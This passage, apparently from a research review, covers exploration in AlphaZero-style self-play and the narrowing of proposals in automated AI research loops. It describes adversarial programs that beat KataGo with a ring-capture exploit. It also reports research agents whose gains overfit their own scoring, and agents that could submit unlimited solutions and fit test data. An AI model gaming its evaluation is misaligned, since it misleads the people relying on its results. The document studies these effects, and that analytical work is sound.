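The noise gets a move tested, but how many more visits it receives depends on the results. If the move with the large noise draw turns out to be bad, with a value of −0.3, the search stops visiting it after three visits. If it is better than the leading move, its average value keeps it near the top and it receives many more.

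The concentration of the noise matters because a tiny boost to every move might not get any of them examined properly. If two moves are drawn at random in proportion to the noise, the chance that they are the same is (α + 1)/(Kα + 1), where K is the number of legal moves. For chess, where α = 0.3, this is about 11 percent, as if the noise were spread evenly over nine moves. An empty Go board has 361 points, and with α = 0.03 the noise is effectively spread over about 11 of them. With α = 0.3, it would be spread over about 84, and the typical boost to each would be 0.003.

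This is why α shrinks as the number of legal moves grows. The product of the two stays at roughly ten, and so does the number of moves that get a large boost. KataGo, which also plays on smaller boards, applies the rule explicitly by setting α to 0.03 × 361 divided by the number of legal moves.

Silver and colleagues report no run without the noise, so its contribution to AlphaZero's strength is uncertain.

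### Variety in the moves played

The noise affects which moves the search tests, but the game reaches a new position only if AlphaZero plays one of them. During training, it picks moves at random in proportion to their share of the visits, so it sometimes plays unlikely ones. In the four-move example, it would play D 1.25 percent of the time. In matches against other programs, it always plays the most visited move.

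Many versions of the method add a temperature τ and make the probability of a move proportional to n(a)^(1/τ). In the example, a temperature of 0.5 raises B's probability from 55 to 68 percent and lowers D's from 1.25 to 0.03 percent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common schedule that lowers the temperature towards zero during training, so the policy becomes greedier.

Every chess game starts from the same position, so even a very rare first move gets many trials. If a first move kept getting one search visit in 800, it would begin about 55,000 of AlphaZero's 44 million training games. Positions late in the game are much less likely to recur. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, ran a version that samples only the first few moves of each game and after that always plays the most visited move. In Connect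 Four, their best setting sampled the first ten moves, and the number of different positions the program visited began to drop abruptly at that depth.

### Keeping noise out of the training target

AlphaZero trains on its visit counts, including the visits that only the noise caused. Most of the moves that the noise promotes are bad, so the network learns to predict some wasted visits. Trudeau and Bowling add that random moves affect the result of the game, which AlphaZero uses as the value target for every position in it. If a random blunder loses the game after a winning position, the value target for that position is a loss.

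Too little noise has its own cost. Wu noticed in informal tests that a good move can get a poor first evaluation, after which the search leaves it alone. KataGo therefore forces some visits and later removes the unnecessary ones:

1. Once a move at the root has received any visits, the search guarantees it at least √(k × P(a) × N) of them, where P(a) includes the noise and k is 2. A move with a noisy prior of 0.05 gets at least nine of 800 visits. The square root keeps the cost down, since a search four times as long forces only twice as many.
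2. After the search, KataGo subtracts up to this number of visits from every move except the most visited one. It stops earlier if a further subtraction would bring the move's score up to that of the most visited move, so it takes away only visits that PUCT would not have made by itself.
3. It drops any move left with a single visit and trains the network on the remaining counts.

Pruning removes most of a bad move's visits from the training target but keeps those of a move that turns out to be good. The search can then explore more without training the network to waste visits. Separating exploration from the training target in this way could also be useful for research policies. Pruning might affect breadth, however, because the noise that leaked into the target had kept the priors of neglected moves slightly above zero. Without it, those moves depend even more on the noise in future searches.

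Wu tested forced visits and pruning in training runs of about two days. The full version reached 1,329 Elo, compared with 1,276 for the version without them. At that gap, the stronger version would score about 58 percent against the weaker one. Without the two techniques, training took about 1.25 times as long to reach the same strength. They made little difference early in training and more later. Wu removed them together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

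KataGo also limits where it uses noise. On about three-quarters of turns, it runs a short search without noise and doesn't train on it. On the rest, it runs a full search with noise and records it for training. The main purpose is to finish more games, because each game gives only one result for training the value estimate, but it also means most moves come from KataGo's best play.

*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) introduces Gumbel AlphaZero, which removes the Dirichlet noise. It samples a set of candidate moves without replacement from the network's probabilities, divides the simulations among them, and repeatedly discards the weaker half. The method aims to fix a problem with short searches, where AlphaZero may not visit every move and can produce a target worse than the network's own policy.

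Sampling without replacement gives unlikely moves a better chance because the most likely move can be drawn only once. If the search draws two candidates from priors of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, the least likely move is among them 7.3 percent of the time, compared with 4.0 percent for two independent draws. But these chances depend on the network's priors. Dirichlet noise has the same distribution for every legal move, so it can lead the search to try a move that the network gives almost no probability. Gumbel AlphaZero would rarely include such a move unless it drew enough candidates to run out of likelier ones.

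### Starting from stored positions

Trudeau and Bowling's program, Go-Exploit, keeps an archive of positions from earlier games or searches. It starts some games from the normal opening position and others from a random position in the archive. Sampling and root noise work as before, but now apply to positions throughout the game.

The experiments tested four versions of the archive on Connect Four and 9×9 Go, with 30 training runs for each. At the end of training, the four versions won 59 to 64 percent of Connect Four games and 64 to 67 percent of Go games against ordinary AlphaZero. A third of the way through training, they had won 75 to 80 percent of Go games. Ordinary AlphaZero eventually did about as well against a fixed reference opponent in Go, so the archive mainly made learning faster.

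Go-Exploit visited more distinct positions, especially late in the game, and its value estimates were more accurate. Better exploration is only part of the explanation, because games that start in the middle are also shorter. Go-Exploit therefore finished about twice as many games per training step, which gave it twice as many independent results to learn from. It learned even faster with KataGo's forced visits and pruning, which suggests that choosing new starting positions and choosing new moves solve partly different problems.

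### What the network learns from the search

If a search explores moves that the network neglects, the network may learn to propose them, or it may keep depending on the search. In *When Search Teaches Style*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested which happens in full-size Go and in 9×9 Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row. During self-play, they adjusted the root priors with a hand-written module that favours urgent tactical moves, such as blocking an opponent's four in a row. They then removed the module and tested how often the trained program found a necessary defence.

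| Test | Gomoku | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested without the module | 13.8 percent | 0.6 percent |
| Trained with the module, tested without it | 26.3 percent | 33.8 percent |
| Trained and tested with the module | 100 percent | 99.6 percent |

The network had learned part of the behaviour, but most of it still came from the search. The network learned almost as much from a gentler version of the module, which raised the priors of urgent moves without forbidding any others. In a separate Gomoku test on one training run, the module's benefit was 17.3 percentage points for familiar patterns but only 1.3 points for new kinds of pattern. So getting the search to try a neglected kind of move doesn't ensure that the policy will propose it in unfamiliar positions.

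In that same test, the network trained without the module found up to 5.5 percent of the familiar defences early in training but none of the 271 by the end, even though its self-play used Dirichlet noise throughout. The sample is small, and the experiments used far less training than AlphaZero. The Go networks played about 1,300 games each, compared with 21 million for AlphaZero. Still, the result suggests random noise may not preserve a rare but important response when the program plays few games.

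Sometimes much cruder exploration is enough. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) trained a network without tree search. In Connect Four and 7×7 Hex, their program played a random legal move 30 percent of the time and otherwise chose the move that led to the position the network rated best. Perfect solvers exist for both games, so they could measure the network's errors exactly. The network's value estimates were more accurate than those of an AlphaZero program that used up to 512 simulations per move.

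One difference is that this program learns from the value of the best available move rather than the final result, even if it then plays a random move. A random blunder therefore affects which positions the network learns about, but doesn't directly change its targets for earlier ones. The experiment changed the value target and the search together, so it doesn't prove that the new target caused the better estimates. In the larger games of Othello and 9×9 Go, the program lost to a search-based opponent when it looked only one move ahead, though adding its value estimates to that opponent's search made the opponent stronger.

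### Blind spots that remain

Strong self-play programs can still miss whole types of position. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. These attackers won more than 97 percent of their games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although they didn't play Go well in general. In the best-known attack, KataGo forms a ring-shaped group of stones and doesn't detect in time that the attacker can capture it. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat strong Go programs without a computer's help.

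A likely explanation is that such positions rarely arise when a program plays against itself. Root noise encourages a single unusual move, and then both sides return to their normal style. If an attack needs ten particular moves in a row, each with a 1 percent chance, it comes up about once in 10^20 attempts. Millions of games are far too few to find such a plan by chance, but a program rewarded for beating one opponent can build it up gradually.

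But a lack of exploration may not be the whole explanation. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested training on hand-made positions of this kind, training repeatedly against new attackers, and changing the network's architecture. Some defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with variations on the same ring. If missing positions were the only problem, supplying them should have helped more. The networks may also have trouble generalising from their training examples, as Li and colleagues' networks did with new patterns.

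In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) trained a team of AlphaZero chess players with an additional incentive to play differently from one another. The team solved twice as many puzzles as a single AlphaZero did on positions that AlphaZero handles badly. Having several attempts at each puzzle would help even a team of similar players, but the diverse team also outperformed a more uniform one. Its members specialised in different openings, and choosing the right player for each opening added 50 Elo points. Exploration within a single player's training had therefore left useful ways of playing undeveloped.

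### What the game supplies

Root noise depends on several features of board games, beginning with a complete list of options. AlphaZero's chess network has an output for each of 4,672 possible moves, and the rules remove the illegal ones. The noise can therefore reach any legal move, however low the probability the network gives it. No such list exists for research ideas. Making a language model's sampling more random favours text that is already plausible under the model. A system could add noise over a list of broad research directions, but someone would have to write that list.

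Testing a move also takes little time. Three wasted simulations take about 0.15 milliseconds, while a wasted idea in the nanoGPT loop uses up a full experiment. The rules also determine the score of a finished game exactly, whereas an experiment's score can be misleading, because an idea may fail due to a bug in the code or look good due to chance variation between training runs.

Finally, AlphaZero gets many chances to correct a bad estimate. If a chess position with 35 legal moves comes up in 10,000 games, any given move will receive at least a fifth of the noise about 170 times. The network also changes between those games, so a move that looked poor early in training may look better once the network evaluates the resulting positions more accurately. By contrast, an unlikely research idea may get only one trial, and a single disappointing result could make the policy stop proposing it.

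## Narrowing in automated research systems

Automated research systems lose variety when training updates the model that proposes ideas, and they can also lose it when the model's weights never change. Experiments that train the proposer test the effect of distillation directly, and those that keep its weights fixed help show what else narrows a search.

### Training on executed ideas

Si and colleagues ran their reinforcement-learning loop on two tasks, one of which was nanoGPT. In the other, the policy proposed changes to a program that used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. The reward for an idea was the small model's best validation accuracy within a fixed time, or zero if the changed program failed. The original program reached 48.0 percent. Each round tested 256 ideas, one per graphics processor.

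GRPO also trains the proposal policy itself, Qwen3-30B. In every round, the policy receives the same prompt with the original code and a request for improvements, so any change in what it proposes comes from training.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward, mathematics task (40 rounds) | 0.253 | 0.343 |
| Mean reward, nanoGPT (68 rounds) | 0.194 | 0.246 |
| nanoGPT proposals using one of two ideas | 51 of 128 | 119 of 128 |

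The average idea got better, but the best reward in each round fluctuated on both tasks without a clear upward trend.

Both favoured nanoGPT ideas are simple. One replaces RMSNorm with LayerNorm, a similar method of rescaling the values inside a network. The other evaluates a running average of the model's weights instead of the latest weights. Together they made up 40 percent of proposals before training. The odds that a proposal used one of them then rose from 0.66 to 13, a factor of 20. This is an average increase of only 4.5 percent per round over 68 rounds, so a small, persistent advantage is enough to displace nearly all other ideas.

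Testing two simple changes 119 times in one round adds little information and leaves nine tests for all other ideas. This is a problem even if both changes are useful. Weight averaging, for instance, is also part of the best nanoGPT recipe from a separate search by the same group.

### Why the simple ideas won

Si and colleagues suggest that the policy learned to avoid ideas whose code fails to run. They sorted the ideas from the first 20 rounds by the length of the reasoning the policy wrote before each one. Code for the 30 percent with the longest reasoning consistently ran successfully less often than code for the 30 percent with the shortest. During training, the reasoning quickly became shorter, while the descriptions of the ideas stayed about the same length. They propose that longer reasoning produces more complex ideas, which are harder to implement. This hypothesis rests on a correlation,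 and the length of the reasoning is only a rough guide to an idea's complexity.

The nanoGPT reward makes the hypothesis plausible. The original code has a validation loss of 3.255, which gives a reward of 1/3.255, or 0.307. The best recipe from the separate search has a loss of 3.141, which would give a reward of 0.318. An excellent idea therefore gets less than 4 percent more reward than an idea that changes nothing, while an idea that crashes gets no reward. If the excellent idea has less than a 96 percent chance of running, it has a lower expected reward than a harmless change that always runs.

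Fewer crashes alone could explain the whole rise in the nanoGPT average reward, from 0.194 to 0.246. If every program that ran had matched the original, those averages would mean that the share of programs that ran rose from 63 to 80 percent. But some programs ran and performed worse than the original, so better ideas may account for part of the gain.

On the mathematics task, quality has more influence on the reward. The best idea in the separate search reached 69.4 percent accuracy, compared with 48.0 percent for the original program. An idea that good would have a higher expected reward than the original program if it ran more than about 69 percent of the time.

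Whether an idea runs also depends on the model that writes the code. For the mathematics task, 84 percent of the ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran when that model implemented them, but only 42 percent ran when GPT-5 did. A good idea that the coding model can't implement gets the same zero as a bad one. The failures mostly involved complicated changes or software packages that the test environment didn't support, so ambitious ideas were especially likely to score zero.

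Si and colleagues tried three fixes, all on the mathematics task:

- They added randomly chosen ideas from the previous round, with their results, to the policy's prompt. Rewards didn't clearly improve in the early rounds.
- They added a bonus for longer output, with a maximum of 0.3. The reasoning stopped getting shorter, but the total reward didn't rise. The maximum bonus was larger than the average accuracy reward at the start of the main run, so writing at length could pay more than a typical idea.
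- They subtracted a penalty for sharing words with ideas from the previous round, measured by Jaccard similarity. Similarity stayed level and accuracy tended to rise, but not markedly more than without the penalty.

These runs were stopped early, so they provide little evidence about whether the fixes would prevent a collapse after 60 or more rounds. A policy can also avoid the third fix's penalty by describing the same method in different words.

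### A search that leaves the weights alone

The separate search was evolutionary, meaning that the model's prompt included earlier ideas and results but the model itself never changed. The first round was a batch of new ideas. In later rounds, part of the batch combined ideas that had beaten the original code, and the rest had to differ from a random sample of earlier ideas. The two parts started out equal, and the share that had to differ then shrank.

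In ten rounds of 50 ideas, this search found the mathematics recipe that reached 69.4 percent accuracy, compared with 68.8 percent for the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. In ten rounds of 80 ideas, it found a nanoGPT recipe that reaches the target loss in 19.7 minutes. The original code takes 35.9 minutes, and the best human entry on the public leaderboard takes about 2.1.

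The evolutionary search improved the best result with 800 nanoGPT ideas, while reinforcement learning failed to do so with about 8,700. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weight updates, because the search could build on earlier results and used Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which are all stronger than Qwen3-30B, the model trained with reinforcement learning.

Access to earlier results helped the search. On nanoGPT, Si and colleagues compared the ideas from the first three rounds of GPT-5's search with the same number of independent GPT-5 ideas. The search was well ahead from the first round in which GPT-5 had access to earlier results.

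Yet two of the three models soon stopped improving. Claude Sonnet 4.5 discovered that a basic policy gradient without clipping did better than standard GRPO on the mathematics task. It used this finding in every later round and reached its best result in round 2, mainly by tuning settings. About 41 percent of its ideas for this task only changed settings, compared with 4 to 5 percent for the other two models. This concentration produced the highest score of the three, so it was a good choice over ten rounds. Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower on this task but kept improving on both tasks.

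### Fewer methods in equally varied words

Zou and colleagues studied which kind of diversity disappears during training. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to imitate successful changes to nanoGPT, using 79 records from its public leaderboard. They then trained it with GRPO against their learned verifier. Before and after GRPO, the model generated eight ideas for each of 28 test prompts.

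| Measure | Change during GRPO |
|---|---|
| Token entropy | −8% |
| Variety of word pairs | −4% |
| Average distance between texts | −5% |
| Entropy over five method families | −24% |
| Number of families among eight ideas | −18% |
| Share of the largest family among eight ideas | +29% |

Token entropy fell only from 2.11 to 1.94, a drop unlikely to alarm anyone watching for collapse. The prompt asks for a single line that starts with a tag naming the method family, so the choice of family takes up very few tokens and has little effect on average entropy.

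The policy also became less responsive to the prompt. Before GRPO, the largest family made up 49 percent of a prompt's eight ideas on average, but the largest family across all prompts made up only 41.5 percent, so the largest family differed between prompts. After GRPO, the two figures were 63 and 62 percent. They can be this close only if attention, the largest family overall, was also the largest for nearly every prompt. The result was stable across five training runs with different random seeds, in which the leading family's overall share averaged 61 percent.

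Remedies that act on tokens did little to prevent this. With an entropy bonus, entropy over method families fell by 27 percent, slightly more than with plain GRPO. It fell by 22 percent with DAPO and by 21 percent with STEER. An entropy term in the advantage worked best of these, with a drop of 9 percent. Plain GRPO lost the least token entropy of all seven training methods. SPOD, the group's own remedy, corrects rewards by method family. It lost 19 percent of its token entropy, yet its entropy over families rose. For a research policy, token entropy may therefore not even rank training methods in the right order.

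### What the narrower policy missed

Zou and colleagues divided their test prompts by leaderboard track. On ten prompts from the track used in training, GRPO raised both the average verifier score and the best score among eight ideas. On 18 prompts from a track with a larger model, the average fell slightly and the best score hardly changed. These scores are the verifier's predictions, so they don't show how the ideas would perform in experiments.

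A second test used changes that leaderboard contributors had made. For each prompt, it measured the share of families with accepted changes that appeared among the policy's eight ideas. This coverage fell from 71 to 57 percent during GRPO. The top-ranked idea became more likely to match accepted changes from the most common family and less likely to match those from rarer families.

In one case, the code took 29.3 minutes to train the model, and the next accepted change added weight decay, a basic optimizer setting that keeps a network's weights small. This saved 4.1 minutes, one of the largest gains in the test set. One of the policy's eight ideas concerned the optimizer before GRPO, but none did afterward, and five concerned attention. The researchers chose this example, but the fall in coverage suggests that it isn't an isolated case.

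Relying on one family becomes a bigger problem as its good ideas run out. In a simulation, Zou and colleagues repeatedly drew a family according to the trained policy's preferences and credited the policy with the next unused improvement from that family's real history. In nine of the 30 rounds, the GRPO policy drew a family with no improvements left. The simulation assumes that the policy does not adjust when a family runs out, though a system with access to its own results might.

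The effect was weaker in a second public test, on changes that speed up the Rust compiler. The leading family's share rose from 23 to 26 percent, and coverage stayed at 73 percent. A narrowed policy can still be very useful. On a commercial recommendation system, Zou and colleagues had a coding agent implement and test the ideas. The top-ranked idea from their policy without SPOD worked 68 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for human experts and 31 percent for GPT-5.5. The policy had gained valuable knowledge from training on the system's history, even though its proposals covered fewer methods.

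### When a better verifier narrows more

A more accurate verifier might protect variety, since it would identify good ideas from unpopular families. Zou and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to their verifier's scores. They measured fidelity, the share of pairs of changes that the verifier ranks correctly, where 0.5 is chance.

| Verifier fidelity | Share of the leading family after training |
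|---|---|
| 0.55 | 49.1% |
| 0.67 | 58.8% |
| 0.83 | 62.5% |

The policy concentrated most with the most accurate scores. To explain this, Zou and colleagues split each idea's GRPO advantage into two parts. If r is the idea's score, μ is the usual score of its family and s is the standard deviation of the scores in its group, then

A = [(r − μ) − average of (r − μ)] / s + (μ − average of μ) / s

with both averages taken over the group. The first part compares the idea with what is normal for its family, and the second compares its family with the other families in the group. A completely ordinary idea from a high-scoring family therefore tends to have a positive advantage, while a good idea from a low-scoring family may have a negative one.

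Noise weakens the second part by increasing s. Suppose a group contains equal numbers of ideas from two families whose average scores differ by 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each family. Then s is about 0.71, and the family difference contributes 1.41 to the gap in advantage. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 raises s to about 1.22 and cuts the contribution to 0.82. With a more accurate verifier, each round of GRPO therefore shifts the policy further toward the stronger family.

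This result can be consistent with the finding of Song and colleagues that self-training with an answer key preserved pass@k in mathematics. Pass@k can stay high while a model loses some of its correct methods, so an accurate filter can preserve coverage even as variety declines.

A research verifier gives graded scores, whereas an answer key only marks answers right or wrong. Graded scores can lead the policy to abandon a family of ideas that works because another family works slightly better. For example, if attention ideas usually save 2 percent of the training time and optimizer ideas save 1.5 percent, more accurate scores make it easier to tell that attention is ahead.

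The experiment still doesn't justify using a worse verifier. All three conditions used the same training settings, so the policy trained on noisy scores may have narrowed less only because it had learned less. A fairer comparison would stop each run at the same level of real performance. Adding noise also doesn't correct systematic bias in the verifier. If a verifier undervalued optimizer ideas, for example, fixing that would make it more accurate and could well make the policy broader.

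### Narrowing without training

*Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies research loops in which the proposer's weights never change. The loops follow autoresearch, a public script by Andrej Karpathy. Claude Opus 4.7 reads the current code and a summary of earlier attempts, then writes an edit with a one-sentence description. The edited program runs for up to five minutes. If its score improves by more than a set noise threshold, the loop keeps the edit and the next attempt builds on it. Otherwise, the loop undoes the edit.

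They ran the loop on four tasks: training a small language model from scratch, teaching a model to follow instructions, fine-tuning a model on school mathematics, and improving a program that prompts a model to answer questions. They measured variety in several ways:

- Surface diversity is the average difference in code between pairs of edits among the last 20 that the loop accepted.
- A clustering program groups the one-sentence descriptions by meaning, and the researchers count the clusters that are still gaining members.
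- A keyword program assigns each accepted edit to one of nine mechanisms, and the entropy formula measures how evenly the last 20 are spread.
- Another program compares the descriptions with the abstracts of 1.1 million machine-learning papers to see how closely they resemble published work.

Over 500 iterations, surface diversity stayed almost flat while the number of active clusters fell by 50 to 70 percent. On the instruction-following task, the entropy over mechanisms fell from 1.76 to 1.18 nats between iterations 30 and 300, equivalent to a drop from about 5.8 effective mechanisms to 3.3. The descriptions also became more similar to published abstracts, which suggests that the model increasingly relied on familiar ideas, though the wording may only have become more standard.

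The entropy over mechanisms covers only accepted edits, so it can fall because other kinds of edit score too low to be accepted, even if the model still proposes them. The clusters are better evidence of narrowing in what the model proposes, because He and colleagues describe them as covering the stream of proposals.

GPT-5.2 and Llama-3.3-70B narrowed as well, and so did a loop built on Aider, a different code-editing tool. A run of 1,000 iterations narrowed further instead of recovering. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.2 reduced the average loss of clusters by iteration 300 only slightly, from 68 to 61 percent.

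### Gains that did not transfer

As the loops narrowed, their scores became less trustworthy. He et al. tested the improved programs on held-out data, which the loops had not used in their decisions. By iteration 300, the gains measured inside the loop were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as the gains on the held-out data.

Part of this gap is expected, because the held-out tests measured skills related to the one being trained, not that skill itself. For example, the loop that improved school mathematics was tested on science questions and harder mathematics problems, and even a real improvement might carry over only partly to those.

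A control makes overfitting a more convincing explanation. It drew edits at random from a fixed pool that the model had written at the start, so the model couldn't adapt its proposals to the results. Multiplying each reported gain by the share that transferred gives approximate held-out gains:

| Task | Adaptive loop, own score | Adaptive loop, held-out | Random edits, own score | Random edits, held-out |
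|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch (loss reduction) | 0.142 | 0.058 | 0.073 | 0.057 |
| Following instructions (points) | 8.9 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| School mathematics (points) | 11.7 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Prompting program (points) | 9.4 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

The adaptive loop gained roughly twice as much as random edits on its own score, but random edits achieved 81 to 98 percent of the loop's gain on the held-out tests. Both methods used the same tests, so the difficulty of transferring between skills can't fully explain why the loop's advantage was smaller there. These percentages are rough because the random edits produced more variable results and smaller gains may transfer more easily.

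He and colleagues argue that the model settles on a small set of edits that reliably improve the loop's score, whether or not they make the underlying system better. The gap widened as the entropy over mechanisms fell, which is consistent with their argument. But narrowing and overfitting are at least partly separate. In a version of the loop that undid changes whose gains failed to transfer, the share of the gain that transferred rose from 44 to 67 percent, but the loop still lost 55 percent of its clusters.

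### Agents that begin in different places

A team of agents can explore more broadly than a single loop if its members work on different things. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, which are often wrong. This problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

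The score is the performance gap recovered:

(method's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (ceiling − weak model's accuracy)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the weak model scores 60 percent and the ceiling is 80 percent, a method that reaches 75 percent recovers 0.75 of the gap. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap.

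Each agent could design and run its own experiments, share findings in a forum, and copy other agents' code. The study compared a condition in which each agent received a different research direction with one in which agents received no separate directions. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the directions were deliberately vague. Examples included using tools to interpret a model's internal activity and changing the weight of training examples.

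Wen and colleagues had Claude assign every idea to one of eleven method families. They calculated the entropy of the families that the agents were working on at the same moment. With nine agents, this entropy can't exceed log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, which it reaches when each agent is working on a different family.

Without assigned directions, the agents quickly converged on a few families of methods, especially self-training, and recovered a little under 0.69 of the gap, almost three times the human result. Agents with assigned directions stayed spread out, made faster progress and recovered 0.97 of the gap after 800 hours of combined work.

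Some of the directed team's variety came from starting its agents in different families. Its persistence is more informative, because the agents could read about each other's successes and were free to switch. The team's better result also suggests that the variety was useful. However, each condition had only one team, whose members shared findings, so nine agents don't count as nine independent experiments.

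The score of 0.97 also needs some caution, because agents could submit unlimited solutions to the scoring program and could therefore fit the test data. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, while the second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics and made results worse on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was within the range of chance. Assigned directions helped the agents find better solutions to the original problem, but many of these solutions depended on particular models and data.

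### Separating the causes

Comparing these systems helps to separate several causes of narrowing.

| System | Training changes the proposer | Proposer sees the system's earlier results | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning by Si and colleagues | Yes | No | Two ideas grew from 40 to 93 percent of proposals |
| GRPO by Zou and colleagues | Yes | No | Leading family grew from 41.5 to 62 percent |
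| Code-editing loops of He and colleagues | No | Yes | Clusters fell by 50 to 70 percent |
| Undirected agents of Wen and colleagues | No | Yes | Agents converged on a few families |

The two systems that included training used the same prompts before and after training, and neither had access to a record of its own results when generating proposals. The additional narrowing must therefore have come from the weight updates. The other two systems narrowed without any weight updates, so distillation is one cause among several.

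The model's initial preferences, or prior, also contribute to narrowing, because each later process can amplify them. During development, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments or selection had taken place. The pool already leaned heavily towards self-training. More rounds of sampling and debate reduced the imbalance but didn't remove it. Similarly, two ideas made up 40 percent of Qwen3-30B's nanoGPT proposals before its first update.

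A shared history can add to this narrowing by showing a model what has already worked. The evolutionary search benefited from its history, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 also kept returning to one early success. Sharing doesn't always cause convergence, since the agents with assigned directions also read a common forum but kept exploring different ideas.

Greedy acceptance, which keeps an edit only if it helps immediately, can reject ideas that need several changes to work. Suppose a new optimizer works well only with a different learning rate. Tested alone, it lowers the score and the loop undoes it. If the model proposes each change 5 percent of the time and chooses them independently, both appear in the same edit only 0.25 percent of the time. The loops of He and colleagues combine greedy acceptance with a strong prior and a history of earlier attempts, so their results don't show how much each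 contributes to the narrowing.

Wen and colleagues point out that a search guided only by scores may abandon a whole direction because one run became unstable, whereas an agent that reads the training logs could find the fault, correct a setting and try again. They base this on development runs, not a controlled comparison.

Narrowing that comes from the prompt is easier to reverse than narrowing that comes from training. If the model's weights are fixed, deleting its history restores its original range of proposals. After distillation, the narrowing is in the weights and carries over to every new conversation. Both could happen in a full research loop, where a greedy search narrows the results and distillation then trains the narrower range into the model.

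### Gaps in the evidence

All of these systems optimised a single automatic score on a limited kind of machine-learning problem. Several experiments involve training small language models, where adjusting the optimiser or learning rate is an obvious thing to try. A system that chooses its own research questions may narrow in other ways, and its results would be harder to score.

The size of the measured effect also depends on who or what assigns the labels. Zou and colleagues found that the leading family's share differed between two trained policies by 29 percentage points with their usual labels, but by only 17 and 12 points with two simpler labelling programs. One of their example proposals is labelled as an architecture change but suggests increasing the learning rate of certain layers, which could equally count as an optimizer change. In the study by He and colleagues, the keyword program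 and a language model agreed well on 200 sampled edits (kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement), but this doesn't establish that the categories are the right ones.

Most of the results come from few independent runs. Si and colleagues describe one main training run per task, and He and colleagues used three random seeds for most tasks and five for one. The verifier fidelity test has one reported figure for each of its three conditions.

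None of these studies includes a long series of complete distillation rounds on open-ended research. Si and colleagues come closest, with 68 rounds of real experiments and weight updates, but each round starts from the original code and can't build on earlier discoveries. The loops of He and colleagues build on accepted edits for hundreds of iterations but never train the proposer. A system that did both would face new problems as its code improved. These might draw the policy towards neglected methods or give a method it favoured early on more chances to spread.

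## Widening what the search tries

A search can stay broad by testing some ideas that the proposal policy rarely suggests, even if the training objective doesn't change. AlphaZero does this by adding random noise to the probabilities of the legal moves. A research program can do something similar by listing broad directions and reserving some tests for each.

### Choosing a direction before writing the idea

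The program first picks a direction, then asks the model to write a proposal within it. Direction i comes up with probability

q(i) = (1 − ε) × p(i) + ε / K

where p(i) is the policy's own probability for the direction, K is the number of directions on the list, and ε is the share of tests reserved for exploration. Nobody has to calculate p(i). The policy writes freely most of the time, and in the remaining share ε the program names a direction drawn evenly from the list.

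In the earlier example, the policy proposed directions A, B and C with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, although C was the best. With ε = 0.25, the probabilities become 0.61, 0.27 and 0.12, and the chance that 20 proposals include none from C falls from 36 percent to about 8 percent. The search can remove the remaining risk by using a quarter of the proposals to take the directions in turn, since those five proposals are enough to try each direction at least once.

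The even share also gives every direction a minimum chance of being tested. C would get one test in twelve on average even if training reduced its probability to zero. This minimum shrinks as the list grows. In a batch of 128 proposals, each direction on a list of ten would average at least 3.2 tests. On a list of 100, the minimum average is only 0.32, and a direction whose probability under the policy has fallen to zero would get no test in about 73 percent of rounds. With a long list, it makes more sense to concentrate exploration on a few directions per round, as AlphaZero's Dirichlet noise does with moves.

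The random draw should happen outside the model, for the reason stated in the title of *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026). One of the paper's correction prompts includes a statement that the model produced the digit 3 in 94.5 percent of 200 runs and a request to match the target distribution instead.

The main difficulty is that directions missing from the list stay untried. He et al. built their list by grouping 187 edits from the public logs of other research loops, and their nine categories covered 96.4 percent of those edits. The list covers what such loops already propose well, but a method that none of them had tried has no category of its own. Adding a "something else" category gives the choice back to the model. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) includes in its comparisons a method that needs no list, in which the model writes a short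 plan at a high temperature and then carries it out at the default temperature. This also leaves the choice to the model, so the plans still come from its own preferences.

Putting the list in the prompt may not be enough either. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes an agent that ran about 100 experiments, one after another, to design an unusual image-recognition network. The research brief suggested directions such as sparse attention and curriculum training, but the agent kept working near its most recent success. A later brief required bold structural ideas and listed five examples, and the agent tried versions of all five. Only two of the 18 experiments in that phase improved the network, by 0.26 percentage points in total. This was a single run and the brief changed in other ways too, but it suggests that an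 agent will test a neglected direction when the instructions require it, and that most such tests fail.

### Why temperature is a poor substitute

Raising the sampling temperature doesn't require a list, but it barely slowed the loss of proposal clusters in He and colleagues' code-editing loops. The effective number of mechanisms among accepted edits rose only from about 3.3 to 3.5.

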